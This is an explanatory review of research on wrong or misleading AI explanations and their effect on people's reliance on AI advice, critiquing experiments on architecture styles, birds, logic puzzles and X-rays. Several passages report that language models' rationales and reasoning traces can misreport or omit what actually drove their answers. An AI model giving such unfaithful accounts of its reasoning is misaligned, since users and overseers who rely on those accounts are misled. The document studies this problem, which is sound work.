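# Misleading explanations from AI advisers: how they harm decisions and what designers can do

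## What an AI explanation claims and how it can be wrong

People who take advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually get an answer, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a label for a picture, and a reason for it. The reason may be a few sentences of text, or an image with the supposedly important parts coloured in. The field of explainable AI (XAI) builds such reasons and aims to help people understand and oversee systems whose workings they cannot see. But the reasons are also computer output, and they can be wrong even when the answer is right.

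*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) begins with an imagined case. A student revising for an art history exam asks an online assistant how to tell two architectural styles apart. The assistant names the styles correctly, so it would get full marks if scored on its answers alone, but the reasons it gives are false, though they sound sensible. The student learns those reasons, sits the exam without the assistant, and fails. The paper then reports an experiment with 160 people in which false reasons did similar harm.

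The advice is the system's answer or recommendation, which in this case is the name of the style. The explanation is anything the system shows a person as the reason for that advice.

### Where explanations come from

The student's assistant is a black-box AI, meaning that its users cannot inspect how it gets from input to output. By contrast, MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis, so its explanation came from the same rules as its advice. A modern neural network has no such rules to list, and often even its designers cannot say why it produced a particular output. Developers have to get the explanation some other way, and three forms are common.

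A feature attribution scores each part of the input for how much it contributed to the output. The parts may be pixels, words or points in a time series (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026), and the person usually sees the scores as a heat map. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a much simpler model that imitates the original model near one case, and takes the scores from the simpler model. SHAP averages how much a feature changes the output across all the combinations of other features it could appear with. Both methods reconstruct the decision after the fact. Baer and colleagues point out that such reconstructions rarely capture a model's reasoning in full, and that different methods can disagree.

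A rationale is an explanation written in ordinary language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe one way to produce rationales, in which one component makes a decision and a second, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a text about it. This training pushes the text towards what people would find convincing, but doesn't guarantee that it matches what the first component did. In a chat assistant, the same language model produces both the answer and the rationale. This doesn't guarantee a match either, because the rationale is also generated text. Spitzer and colleagues note that a model's explanations of itself can differ from its internal decision process.

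A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates before its final answer, which the user may see in full or as a summary. It is more promising than an explanation written after the answer, because the answer can depend on it. Still, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models built to reason at length are more faithful to their internal process than other models, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness it lists is a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Omissions are harder to spot, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models appeared faithful but left key factors out of their reasoning.

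Other forms of explanation include pictures of similar cases for comparison. In most forms, one module generates the advice and another generates the explanation. According to *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues), the two modules typically operate independently, although they exchange information, and they often use different techniques. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) points out that using one imperfect model to explain another adds a second source of error. Either the advice or the explanation can therefore be wrong while the other is right.

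### Unfaithful, factually incorrect, incoherent

An explanation usually makes one claim about what drove the system's output and another about what makes the answer right. Jacovi and Goldberg treat heat maps as claims about what drove the output, which researchers can test, for example, by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the decision changes. A rationale like the one the student got makes both claims, and either can be false. An explanation can also fail to fit the advice it comes with.

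An explanation is unfaithful when it misreports what drove the output. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) created an extreme example in *My, my, how can I resist you?* They told participants that an AI had used the artist, country and lyrics of past Eurovision songs to predict whether they came first or last. No such AI existed. The researchers picked a line of each song's lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it write the explanation. In one explanation, ChatGPT attributed an Austrian song's chances partly to the singer's "emotive delivery" and upbeat tempo, which a system given only the artist, country and lyrics could not have heard. Spillner and colleagues use the term "bogus explanations" for texts like these, which are plausible but have zero faithfulness.

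A factually incorrect explanation is wrong about the case or the subject. Cabitza and colleagues give the example of an odd-one-out puzzle in which the system correctly discards the word "flowers". Its stated reason is that the remaining words denote colours, when the actual reason is that they are all names of flowers. The answer is right and the explanation supports it, but a person who believed the explanation would misunderstand how the puzzle works.

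An explanation is incoherent when it fails to support the advice it accompanies. For example, the assistant might label a building Art Nouveau but describe the features of Art Deco. If the building is Art Nouveau, the explanation is also factually incorrect. If the building is Art Deco, the explanation is correct and the label is wrong, so an alert reader could use the mismatch to catch the error.

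An explanation is wrong if it is unfaithful, factually incorrect or incoherent. It matters which, because an explanation can have one of these faults without the others. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with one that gives the right arguments for the task. For example, an image classifier from 2017 had learned to recognise pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. A heat map highlighting the tag would be perfectly faithful and very useful to the developer, but it would give no reason to think the picture shows a horse. The reverse also happens when a system reaches an answer by a shortcut but gives a sound rationale that it didn't use.

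The faults also differ in who can catch them. Anyone can check whether a feature the explanation mentions is in the picture, a property Spitzer and colleagues call pertinence. Their deliberately wrong explanations were still highly pertinent, so looking at the building would not have exposed them. Catching a factual error takes knowledge of the subject, which is often what the person came to the assistant for. Unfaithfulness is the hardest of the three to catch. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it at all by reading an explanation, since someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

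Readers assess an explanation's plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as how convincing it makes the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. The judge is acting on a false account of the evidence, with legal consequences.

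They also note that "unfaithful" is less clear-cut than the other two labels. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will misdescribe some decisions, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. They conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input. That seems right, but it doesn't help users, who aren't told how faithful a heat map is.

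### Coherence and relevance

Cabitza and colleagues propose a simpler scheme with two dimensions. Coherence is whether the explanation aligns with the advice, and relevance is whether it helps a person interpret the case correctly. An explanation can fail on either dimension or both, which gives three kinds of bad explanation.

They illustrate the scheme with X-rays and heat maps. Consider a similar example, an X-ray of a broken bone. If the system reports a fracture and the map marks the break, the explanation is coherent and relevant. If the system reports a fracture but the map marks healthy bone as the break, the explanation is coherent but irrelevant. The flowers puzzle is also of this kind, which Cabitza and colleagues went on to test. If the system reports no fracture but the map marks the break as suspicious, the explanation is incoherent but relevant. If the system reports no fracture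 and the map marks healthy bone as suspicious, the explanation is incoherent and irrelevant.

The scheme is practical because a researcher needs only the case, the advice and the explanation to apply it. But it does not measure faithfulness, so a rationale could score well on both dimensions and still have no connection to what the system did. The copyright tag would count as irrelevant even though it is the true cause of the output.

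Cabitza and colleagues call all three kinds "misleading". It is probably better to call them wrong, and to keep "misleading" for explanations that lead a person to a worse decision or a false belief, whether or not they are wrong. The two categories overlap a good deal but are not the same.

### Right and wrong advice, right and wrong explanations

The advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In each one, the person can accept or reject the advice, and Morrison and colleagues chart all the resulting paths.

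| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | The person has good grounds to accept, but may still reject | The person may reject right advice, or accept it and learn a false rule |
| **Wrong advice** | The explanation may lend support to the error | The flaw may expose the error, or a plausible reason may hide it |

Researchers have covered these cells unevenly. Spitzer and colleagues' table of recent studies lists eleven on wrong advice with right explanations, but only three on right advice with wrong explanations, which is the student's situation. In that cell, a bad explanation can make people wary of good advice and lead them to discard it, which Cabitza and colleagues call the "XAI halo effect". The student's case shows the other danger, because the harm came from accepting the advice.

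It isn't obvious what a right explanation of wrong advice, the bottom left cell, would be. Spitzer and colleagues count an explanation as incorrect when it fails to justify the class that the AI predicted, whatever the true class is. By that definition, a "correct" explanation of a wrong label is a good description of the wrong architectural style. It is coherent and may be faithful, but it generally won't be true of the building. Studies that report showing people correct explanations of wrong advice usually use "correct" in this sense.

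A correct explanation can mislead, because the more convincing its case for a wrong answer, the more reason a person has to accept that answer. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "white-box paradox". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, says that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice may be worse than an uninformative explanation of right advice. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) notes that an explanation of a wrong answer can alert people to the mistake if it is bad enough, or entice them to accept the answer if it looks credible.

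A correct explanation can also mislead by being incomplete. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because nothing in the explanation conflicts with the doctor's understanding of the case, even though the underlying model does. The paper also mentions explanations that cite every available feature when most had no effect on the decision. Such an explanation hides which features mattered, even if everything in it is true.

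People also misread explanations. Baer and colleagues asked 200 participants to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph. Even when the highlights were fully correct, only some people predicted well above chance. When asked afterwards what the AI had been using, some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

A wrong explanation can also help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is incorrect. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, but users would still make better decisions with them, because the sensible-looking highlights would appear with the correct outputs. The users would also come away with false beliefs about the system. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an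 explanation is faithful.

### Measuring reliance

To find out whether explanations help or harm, researchers need to measure what people do with the advice. The basic measure is team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI advice. It falls when people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). Designers of most of these systems hope for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

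Trust is a poor substitute for any of these. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and stress that a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, higher trust in the AI was associated with poorer performance. The rate at which people agree with the AI is not a much better measure, because it counts agreement with right and wrong advice alike.

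The usual definition of over-reliance counts any wrong answer that matches the AI's advice, even if the person would have given it anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. This design allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

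A small worked example shows why the separate error rates matter. Take a yes/no task and an AI that is right 80% of the time. A person working with it accepts 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer. Team accuracy is therefore

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 78%.

Now the developer adds persuasive explanations, and acceptance rises to 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice:

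0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 78%.

| Out of 100 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 2 |
| **Decisions that follow the AI** | **86** | **94** |
| **Right final decisions** | **78** | **78** |

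If we measure trust by how often the person follows the AI, trust rose but accuracy stayed the same. The person made four fewer mistakes from under-reliance and four more from over-reliance. They also got worse at telling right advice from wrong, and now barely do so. The gap between how often they accept each has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.

Neither version achieves complementary performance, because the AI alone would score 80%. To beat that score, the person would have to reject wrong advice more than four times as readily as right advice, since right advice is four times as common. Without explanations the ratio is three to one (30% against 10%), and with them it is two to one. These numbers are invented, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found the same pattern. Explaining the AI's top prediction raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was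 wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says of the wider literature that explanations rarely enable complementary performance in AI-advised decision making.

The tie at 78% also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the person behaves exactly the same way but the AI is right 90% of the time, the explanations raise team accuracy from 84% to 86.5%. If the AI is right 60% of the time, they lower it from 66% to 61%. Experimenters choose the AI's accuracy, and their choices vary widely. Spitzer and colleagues gave their participants only correct advice, the simulated assistant of Cabitza and colleagues was right on 13 of 19 puzzles, and the supposed song predictor of Spillner and colleagues was right half the time. The same change in people's behaviour could show up as a benefit in one of these experiments and as harm in another.

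## An experiment with right advice and wrong explanations

Spitzer and colleagues released a preprint on the experiment behind the art history story in September 2024, revised it in January 2025, and published a journal version that November. The data are the same in the preprint and the journal version, but the researchers interpreted some results differently in the latter, including one of the main ones.

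The researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the explanation, so they kept the advice right throughout and varied only what came with it. When advice is sometimes wrong, a bad decision can come from either the advice or the explanation.

### How the experiment worked

Participants sorted pictures of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. The authors chose these with help from architecture researchers because the styles share features and are hard to tell apart. Most people know little about them, and guessing gets a third of the answers right.

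On one day in August 2024, Spitzer and colleagues recruited 186 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for finding paid study participants. They kept 160 after excluding people who ran out of time, dropped out or clicked the same answer throughout. Participants earned £2.25 plus 4p for each picture they got right, and took about 15 minutes on average.

Everyone began by reading an accurate description of each style. Art Nouveau has curving, asymmetrical lines, for example, while Georgian buildings are symmetrical and made of brick, stone and wood. Participants then sorted six pictures without help. Next, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 40, and everyone sorted 12 more pictures. One group had no AI support, the second saw only the AI's advice, the third saw the advice with a correct explanation, and the fourth saw it with an incorrect one. Anyone could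 press a button to reopen the descriptions. Everyone then sorted six new pictures without AI support. Finally, they described each style in their own words and filled in a questionnaire.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, produced both the advice and the explanations. For the correct explanations, the researchers asked it to name the style and give its reasons in two or three sentences. For the incorrect ones, they told it that they were studying how false explanations mislead people, and asked for an explanation that did not match the classification but used "actual elements of the image". They then checked the output. The incorrect explanations were incoherent and factually incorrect, but they mentioned things that participants could see in the picture. One example in the paper cites symmetrical windows and brickwork, both real features of Georgian buildings.

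The table shows the results for each group. The first column is each group's final accuracy minus its reported improvement.

| Group | Before, no AI (6 pictures) | With support (12 pictures) | After, no AI (6 pictures) | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
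| Advice and incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

### Accuracy with support

All three groups with AI advice did far better than the group without it. Even with incorrect explanations, people got 86.0% of the pictures right, against 60.8% for people working alone.

The group with incorrect explanations scored 6.5 percentage points below the group with correct ones, a difference of about 0.8 pictures per person out of 12. If the type of explanation made no difference, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large would be 2.1% (p = .021). That is below the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

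But this comparison can't show whether wrong explanations do harm, because correct explanations may have helped. A better comparison is with people who saw the advice alone. They scored 87.9%, only 1.9 points above the group with incorrect explanations, or about a quarter of a picture per person. The experiment therefore did not detect any harm from adding a wrong explanation (p = .293). The other 4.6 points of the 6.5-point gap are between advice alone and advice with correct explanations, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference.

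With only 40 people per group, the experiment doesn't rule out harm either. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points worse than advice alone to about 5 points better, and a 9-point loss would matter a good deal in practice. Still, Spitzer and colleagues' own test doesn't support the claim in their discussion that incorrect explanations decreased performance compared with advice alone.

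Spitzer and colleagues also had trouble classifying people's mistakes. They counted "detrimental overrides", cases where a person rejects right advice in favour of their own wrong answer. The advice was always right, so every mistake in the three AI groups was an override. The override rates were 12.1% with advice alone, 7.5% with correct explanations and 14.0% with incorrect ones. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance, but in the preprint they took the high rate in the last group as a sign that people "overrely on the AI". They dropped that sentence from the results in the journal version.

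Some participants may have rejected right advice because they noticed that the explanation didn't match it. For example, a participant who had just read that Art Nouveau buildings are curved and asymmetrical might see the AI label a building Art Nouveau and justify this with features of another style. The participant could reasonably doubt the label, but would lose a point for rejecting it. This would be an example of the XAI halo effect, in which a bad explanation discredits good advice. The data can't confirm that this happened, because the paper reports only one answer per picture. Without an answer from before the advice appeared, nobody can tell who changed their mind and in which direction.

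The questionnaire results are inconclusive. Average trust in the AI was 48.8% with correct explanations, 47.1% with incorrect ones and 44.7% with advice alone. The authors conclude that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct, but the differences are small and the authors report no statistical test of them. The group that never received AI support reported average trust of 46.3%, higher than the group that had just received 12 right answers in a row without explanations, so it isn't clear what the ratings were measuring.

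### Accuracy after the support ended

The six pictures at the end are the closest match to the exam in the story, which the student takes without the assistant and fails. People who had seen incorrect explanations got 63.3% of these pictures right, compared with 72.5% for those who had seen correct ones, a gap of 9.2 points, or about half a picture out of six.

The p-value for this gap was .085. In the preprint, Spitzer and colleagues called it significant and said it supported their first hypothesis, that incorrect explanations lower "procedural knowledge", the ability to do the task. They used a threshold of 10%, where most researchers would use 5%. In the journal version, they call the same result a trend and say the data do not support the hypothesis. In the abstract, they still say that the experiment demonstrated impaired procedural knowledge, so someone who reads only the abstract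 would not learn about the change.

There is also a problem with how the researchers adjusted the p-values. Running more tests makes it more likely that one comes out significant by luck, so they used a standard correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. They compared the incorrect-explanation group with three other groups, but the corrected values for accuracy are only about twice the uncorrected ones, which would be right for two tests. With a factor of three, .085 becomes about .13. The result with support remains significant, since .021 becomes about .03.

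A bigger concern is that the two groups weren't equally good to begin with. Each group sorted 240 pictures in total before the AI support and another 240 after it. Before the support, the group that later got correct explanations sorted 141 pictures correctly, and the group that later got incorrect ones sorted 125. Afterwards the totals were 174 and 152. The first group's lead grew from 16 pictures to 22, so most of the final gap was there at the start.

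The head start was bad luck in the random assignment. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups at the start (p = .498), but that does not make the groups equal, and none of their regression models includes the starting score. When they compared improvement instead, participants given incorrect explanations improved 2.5 points less than those given correct ones (p = .97), with a confidence interval from 17 points less to 12 points more. The head start may also have contributed to the gap while participants had support, although starting skill presumably matters less when the right answer is on the screen.

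People in all three AI groups improved. The gain was 11.2 points with incorrect explanations and just under 14 points in each of the other two AI groups, while the group without AI dropped 2.9 points. This makes sense if people learned from the labels, since twelve pictures labeled with the right style are a decent set of practice examples regardless of the accompanying text.

More surprisingly, correct explanations added nothing measurable. The group that saw only the advice improved by 33 pictures, exactly as much as the group that also saw correct explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) later found a similar result when it tested explanations that language models had written to teach people a strategy. Even the explanations that language models graded highly gave people no advantage over working out the strategy alone. Short explanations by human experts, focused on the core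 rule, did help learners who were already doing better at the start. Those findings are tentative because they come from exploratory comparisons of subgroups.

### Did people lose skill?

Spitzer and colleagues also compared each group's accuracy with support to its accuracy once the support ended. Accuracy fell by 22.5 points in the group given advice alone, 20.0 in the group given correct explanations and 22.7 in the group given incorrect ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that incorrect explanations hinder people from retaining what they learned.

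A fall like this is hard to interpret as a loss of skill. With the AI's support, people could copy its answers, so their accuracy partly reflected the AI's. Accuracy also fell by 9.6 points in the group without AI, which had no support to lose, perhaps because people were tired or the last six pictures were harder. Better evidence of lost skill would be people doing worse than they had before they used the AI, and none of the AI groups did.

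The study's statistical model takes the fall in the no-AI group as its baseline. The extra fall was 13.1 points for incorrect explanations, 12.9 for advice alone and 10.4 for correct explanations. The 2.7-point difference between correct and incorrect explanations could easily be noise, because each of the two estimates has a standard error of 5 points. According to the journal version, correct explanations give some protection, with "significantly less additional decline". But the p-value attached to that claim (.036) compares people who saw correct explanations with people who had no AI, not with people who saw incorrect explanations.

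### Describing the styles

The written descriptions are the strongest evidence that wrong explanations damaged people's understanding. ChatGPT graded each person's account of the three styles from 0 to 5 against the reference descriptions, and the authors converted the grades to percentages. The group with incorrect explanations averaged 54.6%, the lowest of the four and significantly below the 62.4% for the group with advice alone (p = .046).

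This comparison is the right one because both groups saw the same kind of advice and only one saw the false reasons. The accuracy scores and the descriptions could also both be right. People may have learned to recognise the styles from the labelled pictures while becoming confused about what defines each style. Spitzer and colleagues describe this as making the right decisions for the wrong reasons and liken it to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

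The evidence is thin, though. The group with incorrect explanations did not score significantly below the group with correct ones (p = .104) or the group without AI (p = .241), but the authors say in their discussion that incorrect explanations left people's reasoning below that of the group without AI. They also used one-sided tests, so they tested only for harm. That is defensible, since they registered their hypotheses in advance, but a two-sided test would double the p-value of .046 to about .09. Nobody described the styles before the experiment, so there is no way to check whether the groups started out equal.

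The grading is another concern, because ChatGPT scored the answers and a language model can favour certain kinds of writing. The preprint included no other check on the scores. For the journal version, two people also graded answers, and the paper reports an agreement of 0.755 between them and ChatGPT, which it describes as good. This makes large grading errors less likely.

A high grade could mean that a participant understood the architectural styles or that they remembered the descriptions they had been given. ChatGPT compared each answer with those descriptions, which participants had read at the start and could reopen while they worked. One sample answer that received 4.33 out of 5 follows them closely, down to the "stucco, terra-cotta" of Art Deco buildings. People who saw advice without explanations had less to read and may have reopened the descriptions more often, but the paper doesn't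 report how often each group did so. If the advice-only group did reopen them more, some of the difference in scores would come from the extra time they spent with accurate text, rather than from harm done by the false explanations.

### The misinformation effect

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm they describe a misinformation effect, a term from memory research. They cite work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues in the 1970s on how incorrect information can distort a person's memory of an event. They propose that an AI's explanations can distort a person's understanding of a subject in the same way. The person adds a false reason to what they already know and later relies on both. Because the advice was right, the person notices no problem at the time. Spitzer and colleagues call this an "illusion of understanding", which only becomes a problem when the person has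 to work without the AI. They also cite studies in which memory distortions persisted after someone corrected the false information. If explanations work the same way, telling a user later that the reason was wrong may not undo the harm.

The idea is plausible, and the experiment is roughly suited to testing it. Participants read accurate descriptions, then up to 12 false explanations, and then wrote down what they knew. If there is a misinformation effect, their answers should repeat false claims they had read, such as that symmetrical brickwork is typical of Art Nouveau. The authors report how correct each answer was overall, but not how often people repeated a specific false claim. A low score could also come from a vague or incomplete answer. They have published all the answers, so another researcher could count the false claims without running a new experiment.

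The researchers also suggest that incorrect explanations make the task more demanding. People who saw them rated the task load at 33.6%, compared with 28.3% for correct explanations and 28.8% for advice alone, and people who reported a higher load tended to do worse on the last six pictures. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that the decrease in procedural knowledge "stems from" the higher load, but in the journal version they say only that load plays a role. The weaker claim is safer because the link between load and accuracy was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .097), and participants rated the load after they had finished the last pictures. People who had just struggled with those pictures may have rated the task as more demanding for that reason.

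### How far the result carries

The researchers deliberately made every explanation in that group wrong. They acknowledge that this is unlikely in real use, where people see a mixture of correct, incomplete and false reasons. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. A person who sees 12 mismatched explanations in a row has more chances to notice that something is wrong, and may start to ignore the text. When only one explanation in ten is wrong, people may trust it more because the other nine are correct.

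The experiment may understate the harm from false reasons that an assistant gives by mistake. GPT-4o had instructions to contradict its own classification, so a reader could have caught many of the false reasons by checking the descriptions. An assistant that makes a mistake without such instructions will often give a reason that fits its answer but is false about the subject. That kind of reason is probably harder to catch, and it is closer to what happens to the student in the story.

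The authors also point out that their participants were beginners doing a single task with text explanations. Experts might spot the errors, and people might respond differently to a misleading picture. Other researchers have varied the correctness of explanations for identifying birds and solving logic puzzles, but they focused on the decisions people made while they had the AI's help.

The experiment also did not measure long-term effects. The whole session took about a quarter of an hour, and the last pictures came straight after the AI's support ended. Spitzer and colleagues think that longer exposure could entrench misunderstandings and that their study may underestimate the effect. That could be true, but people who use an assistant for months also learn from teachers, textbooks and their own mistakes, any of which might correct a false belief. When the researchers advise designers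 to make explanations correct for the sake of long-term knowledge, they go well beyond the evidence from a test taken a few minutes later.

In ordinary learning, an AI's answers can be wrong as well as its reasons. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) followed people solving game theory and Python programming problems with a language model. One participant changed a right answer to a game theory problem to a wrong one after the model made an incorrect suggestion. Another adopted the model's wrong answer. This is over-reliance in the usual sense, which could not happen in the building experiment because the advice there was right.

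How an assistant presents itself may also matter. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), students in an introductory university physics course discussed their own misconceptions with an AI that played a fellow student. They learned more than a control group that talked to the AI about historical figures in physics. The researchers argue that an AI presented as a peer doesn't need to be as accurate as one presented as an instructor. Students may be more willing to argue with a classmate than with a teacher. But the study did not compare correct explanations with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the students would have caught a wrong one from the AI.

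## Other experiments that varied the correctness of explanations

Other researchers have avoided some of the building experiment's limits by mixing correct and incorrect explanations within a session, recruiting people who knew the subject, or hiding the advice so that only the explanation could help. They used bird photographs, logic puzzles, chest X-rays and graphs. Their results are hard to combine, partly because each team defined a correct explanation differently.

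| Task | People | How often the advice was right | What counted as a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 136, from novices to experienced birders | 50% | It fits the species the AI named, even if that species is wrong |
| Logic puzzles | 22 master's students | 68% | It supports the advice and helps a person solve the puzzle |
| Chest X-rays | 85 doctors and medical students | 70% | It reports facts that are true of the patient |
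| Graphs | 200 people with degrees | No advice shown in the test | It highlights the stretch of the graph that decided the output |

### Identifying birds

Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to name the species of 12 birds from photographs. They recruited participants through birding and conservation groups and through Prolific, where they looked for people working in fields such as nature or animals. For each bird, participants gave an answer, pressed a button to see the AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again. The building experiment did not record a first answer.

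The AI's advice could be right or wrong, and its explanation could be correct or incorrect. Each participant saw three birds for each of the four combinations, so the AI was right on half of the birds they saw, although it had been right on 86% of the 1,864 images from which the researchers chose.

About half of the participants got explanations as text, such as a sentence about a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. The rest got three photographs of the birds that the system found most similar. An incorrect text misdescribed the species the AI had named, and an incorrect set of photographs had at least two birds of some other species. The researchers collected these errors by running an existing system and sorting its output.

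Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) published a second analysis, *Imperfections of XAI*, which looks at people's cognitive styles instead of the wording of the explanations. They call it a novel study and don't mention reusing any data. But both papers report 136 participants, 12 birds per person and a stock of 66 images of 43 species, and the second paper's conclusion still lists assertive wording among the things tested. The participants are almost certainly the same people, so the second paper is not a replication of the first.

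A quiz on six birds split the participants into 83 "experts", who averaged 84% on it, and 53 "non-experts", who averaged 39%. These labels are relative, since even the experts correctly named fewer than half of the birds on their own in the main task, which used warblers, sparrows and other families with many similar species. The non-experts correctly named 6% to 8%.

Non-experts mostly copied the AI. With its help they got 43% to 46% right, less than the 50% they would have got by copying every answer. Experts improved from about 47% to about 56% with the AI's help, so they achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better with the AI than either did alone. This held even when the explanations were incorrect.

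Non-experts were less accurate when explanations were incorrect. Their final accuracy was 42.9% with incorrect text and 48.8% with correct text, and 36.7% with incorrect photographs and 49.3% with correct ones. The gap for photographs seems to come from non-experts rejecting correct advice. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs were incorrect. Since half of the advice was right, this alone would lower their accuracy by about 13 points, roughly the whole gap. In one passage, Spitzer and colleagues state the reverse, that non-experts accepted correct advice more often with incorrect explanations, but that is hard to believe given the accuracy figures.

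When experts started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the wrong bird the AI had named (p < .001). Text explanations had no such effect.

This result may be partly due to how the researchers defined an incorrect explanation. In one case, the AI identified a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee Warblers. The explanation counts as incorrect because it doesn't match the advice, yet it shows the right species, so an expert could use it to identify the bird correctly.

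The experiment's main weakness is that correct and incorrect explanations came with different birds. The researchers picked ten examples for each combination, and a system may well produce worse explanations for pictures that are harder for everyone. The analysis by cognitive style suggests that this happened. Participants who reported on a questionnaire that they think more easily in words than in images appeared to lose most from incorrect text, with final accuracy 12.5 points lower than with correct text. But their first answers, before they saw any advice, were already 8.3 points lower on those birds, which is about two-thirds of the gap.

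The statistical models adjust for differences between people but not between birds. Even so, they show no significant effect of explanation correctness on the accuracy of final decisions. Spitzer and colleagues report this in their hypothesis tests, but write in their discussion that imperfect explanations affect team performance. There is stronger evidence that explanations changed whose answer people went with, though the difference between birds affects that too. The findings on cognitive style need the most caution because they rest on small subgroups and, as the researchers acknowledge, psychologists dispute whether cognitive styles are a sound concept.

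Morrison and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded. For each combination of advice and explanation, every participant saw one bird with assertive wording ("definitely"), one with hesitant wording ("might be") and one with neutral wording. They expected the wording to change the effect of incorrect explanations, partly because an earlier study of mammogram reading had found that assertiveness affected clinicians' trust in an AI.

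The experiment gives little support for that idea. In an appendix to the later paper, Spitzer and colleagues explain that they left the wording out because they had found no significant difference between experts and non-experts. Wording could still do harm, since each person saw only one bird per wording in each combination, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Participants said they would prefer the tone to depend on how the AI behaves and how the decision affects people, which sounds sensible but doesn't show that such a tone would help them decide.

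### Solving logic puzzles

Cabitza and colleagues gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles and a mock-up of ChatGPT with prepared answers. The mock-up gave 13 right answers, seven with a correct explanation and six with an irrelevant one, as in the puzzle about names of flowers. Its six wrong answers all had bad explanations too.

When the advice was right, students solved more puzzles with correct explanations than with irrelevant ones (p < .001). The researchers show the averages only in a chart, but they report that a randomly chosen score from the correct-explanation condition would be higher than one from the irrelevant-explanation condition about 79% of the time. This is a large effect, and on its face it is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a bad explanation can make right advice less helpful.

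However, no puzzle appeared with both kinds of explanation, and the researchers did not balance the two sets for difficulty. They say that the puzzles with irrelevant explanations were easier, and conclude that the true effect is probably larger than the one they measured. But they give no difficulty figures for either set, and with six puzzles in one and seven in the other, one unusually easy or hard puzzle could shift the average considerably.

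The order of the puzzles may also have affected the results. To build trust, the researchers put nine of the 13 right answers at the start. The other four came later, along with the wrong ones. If irrelevant explanations were more common in the later part, students might have done worse there because they were tired or had begun to catch the AI making mistakes. The researchers don't report which explanations came when. They reasonably call the study exploratory.

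### Reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough not to depend wholly on the AI but who might still use its help. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

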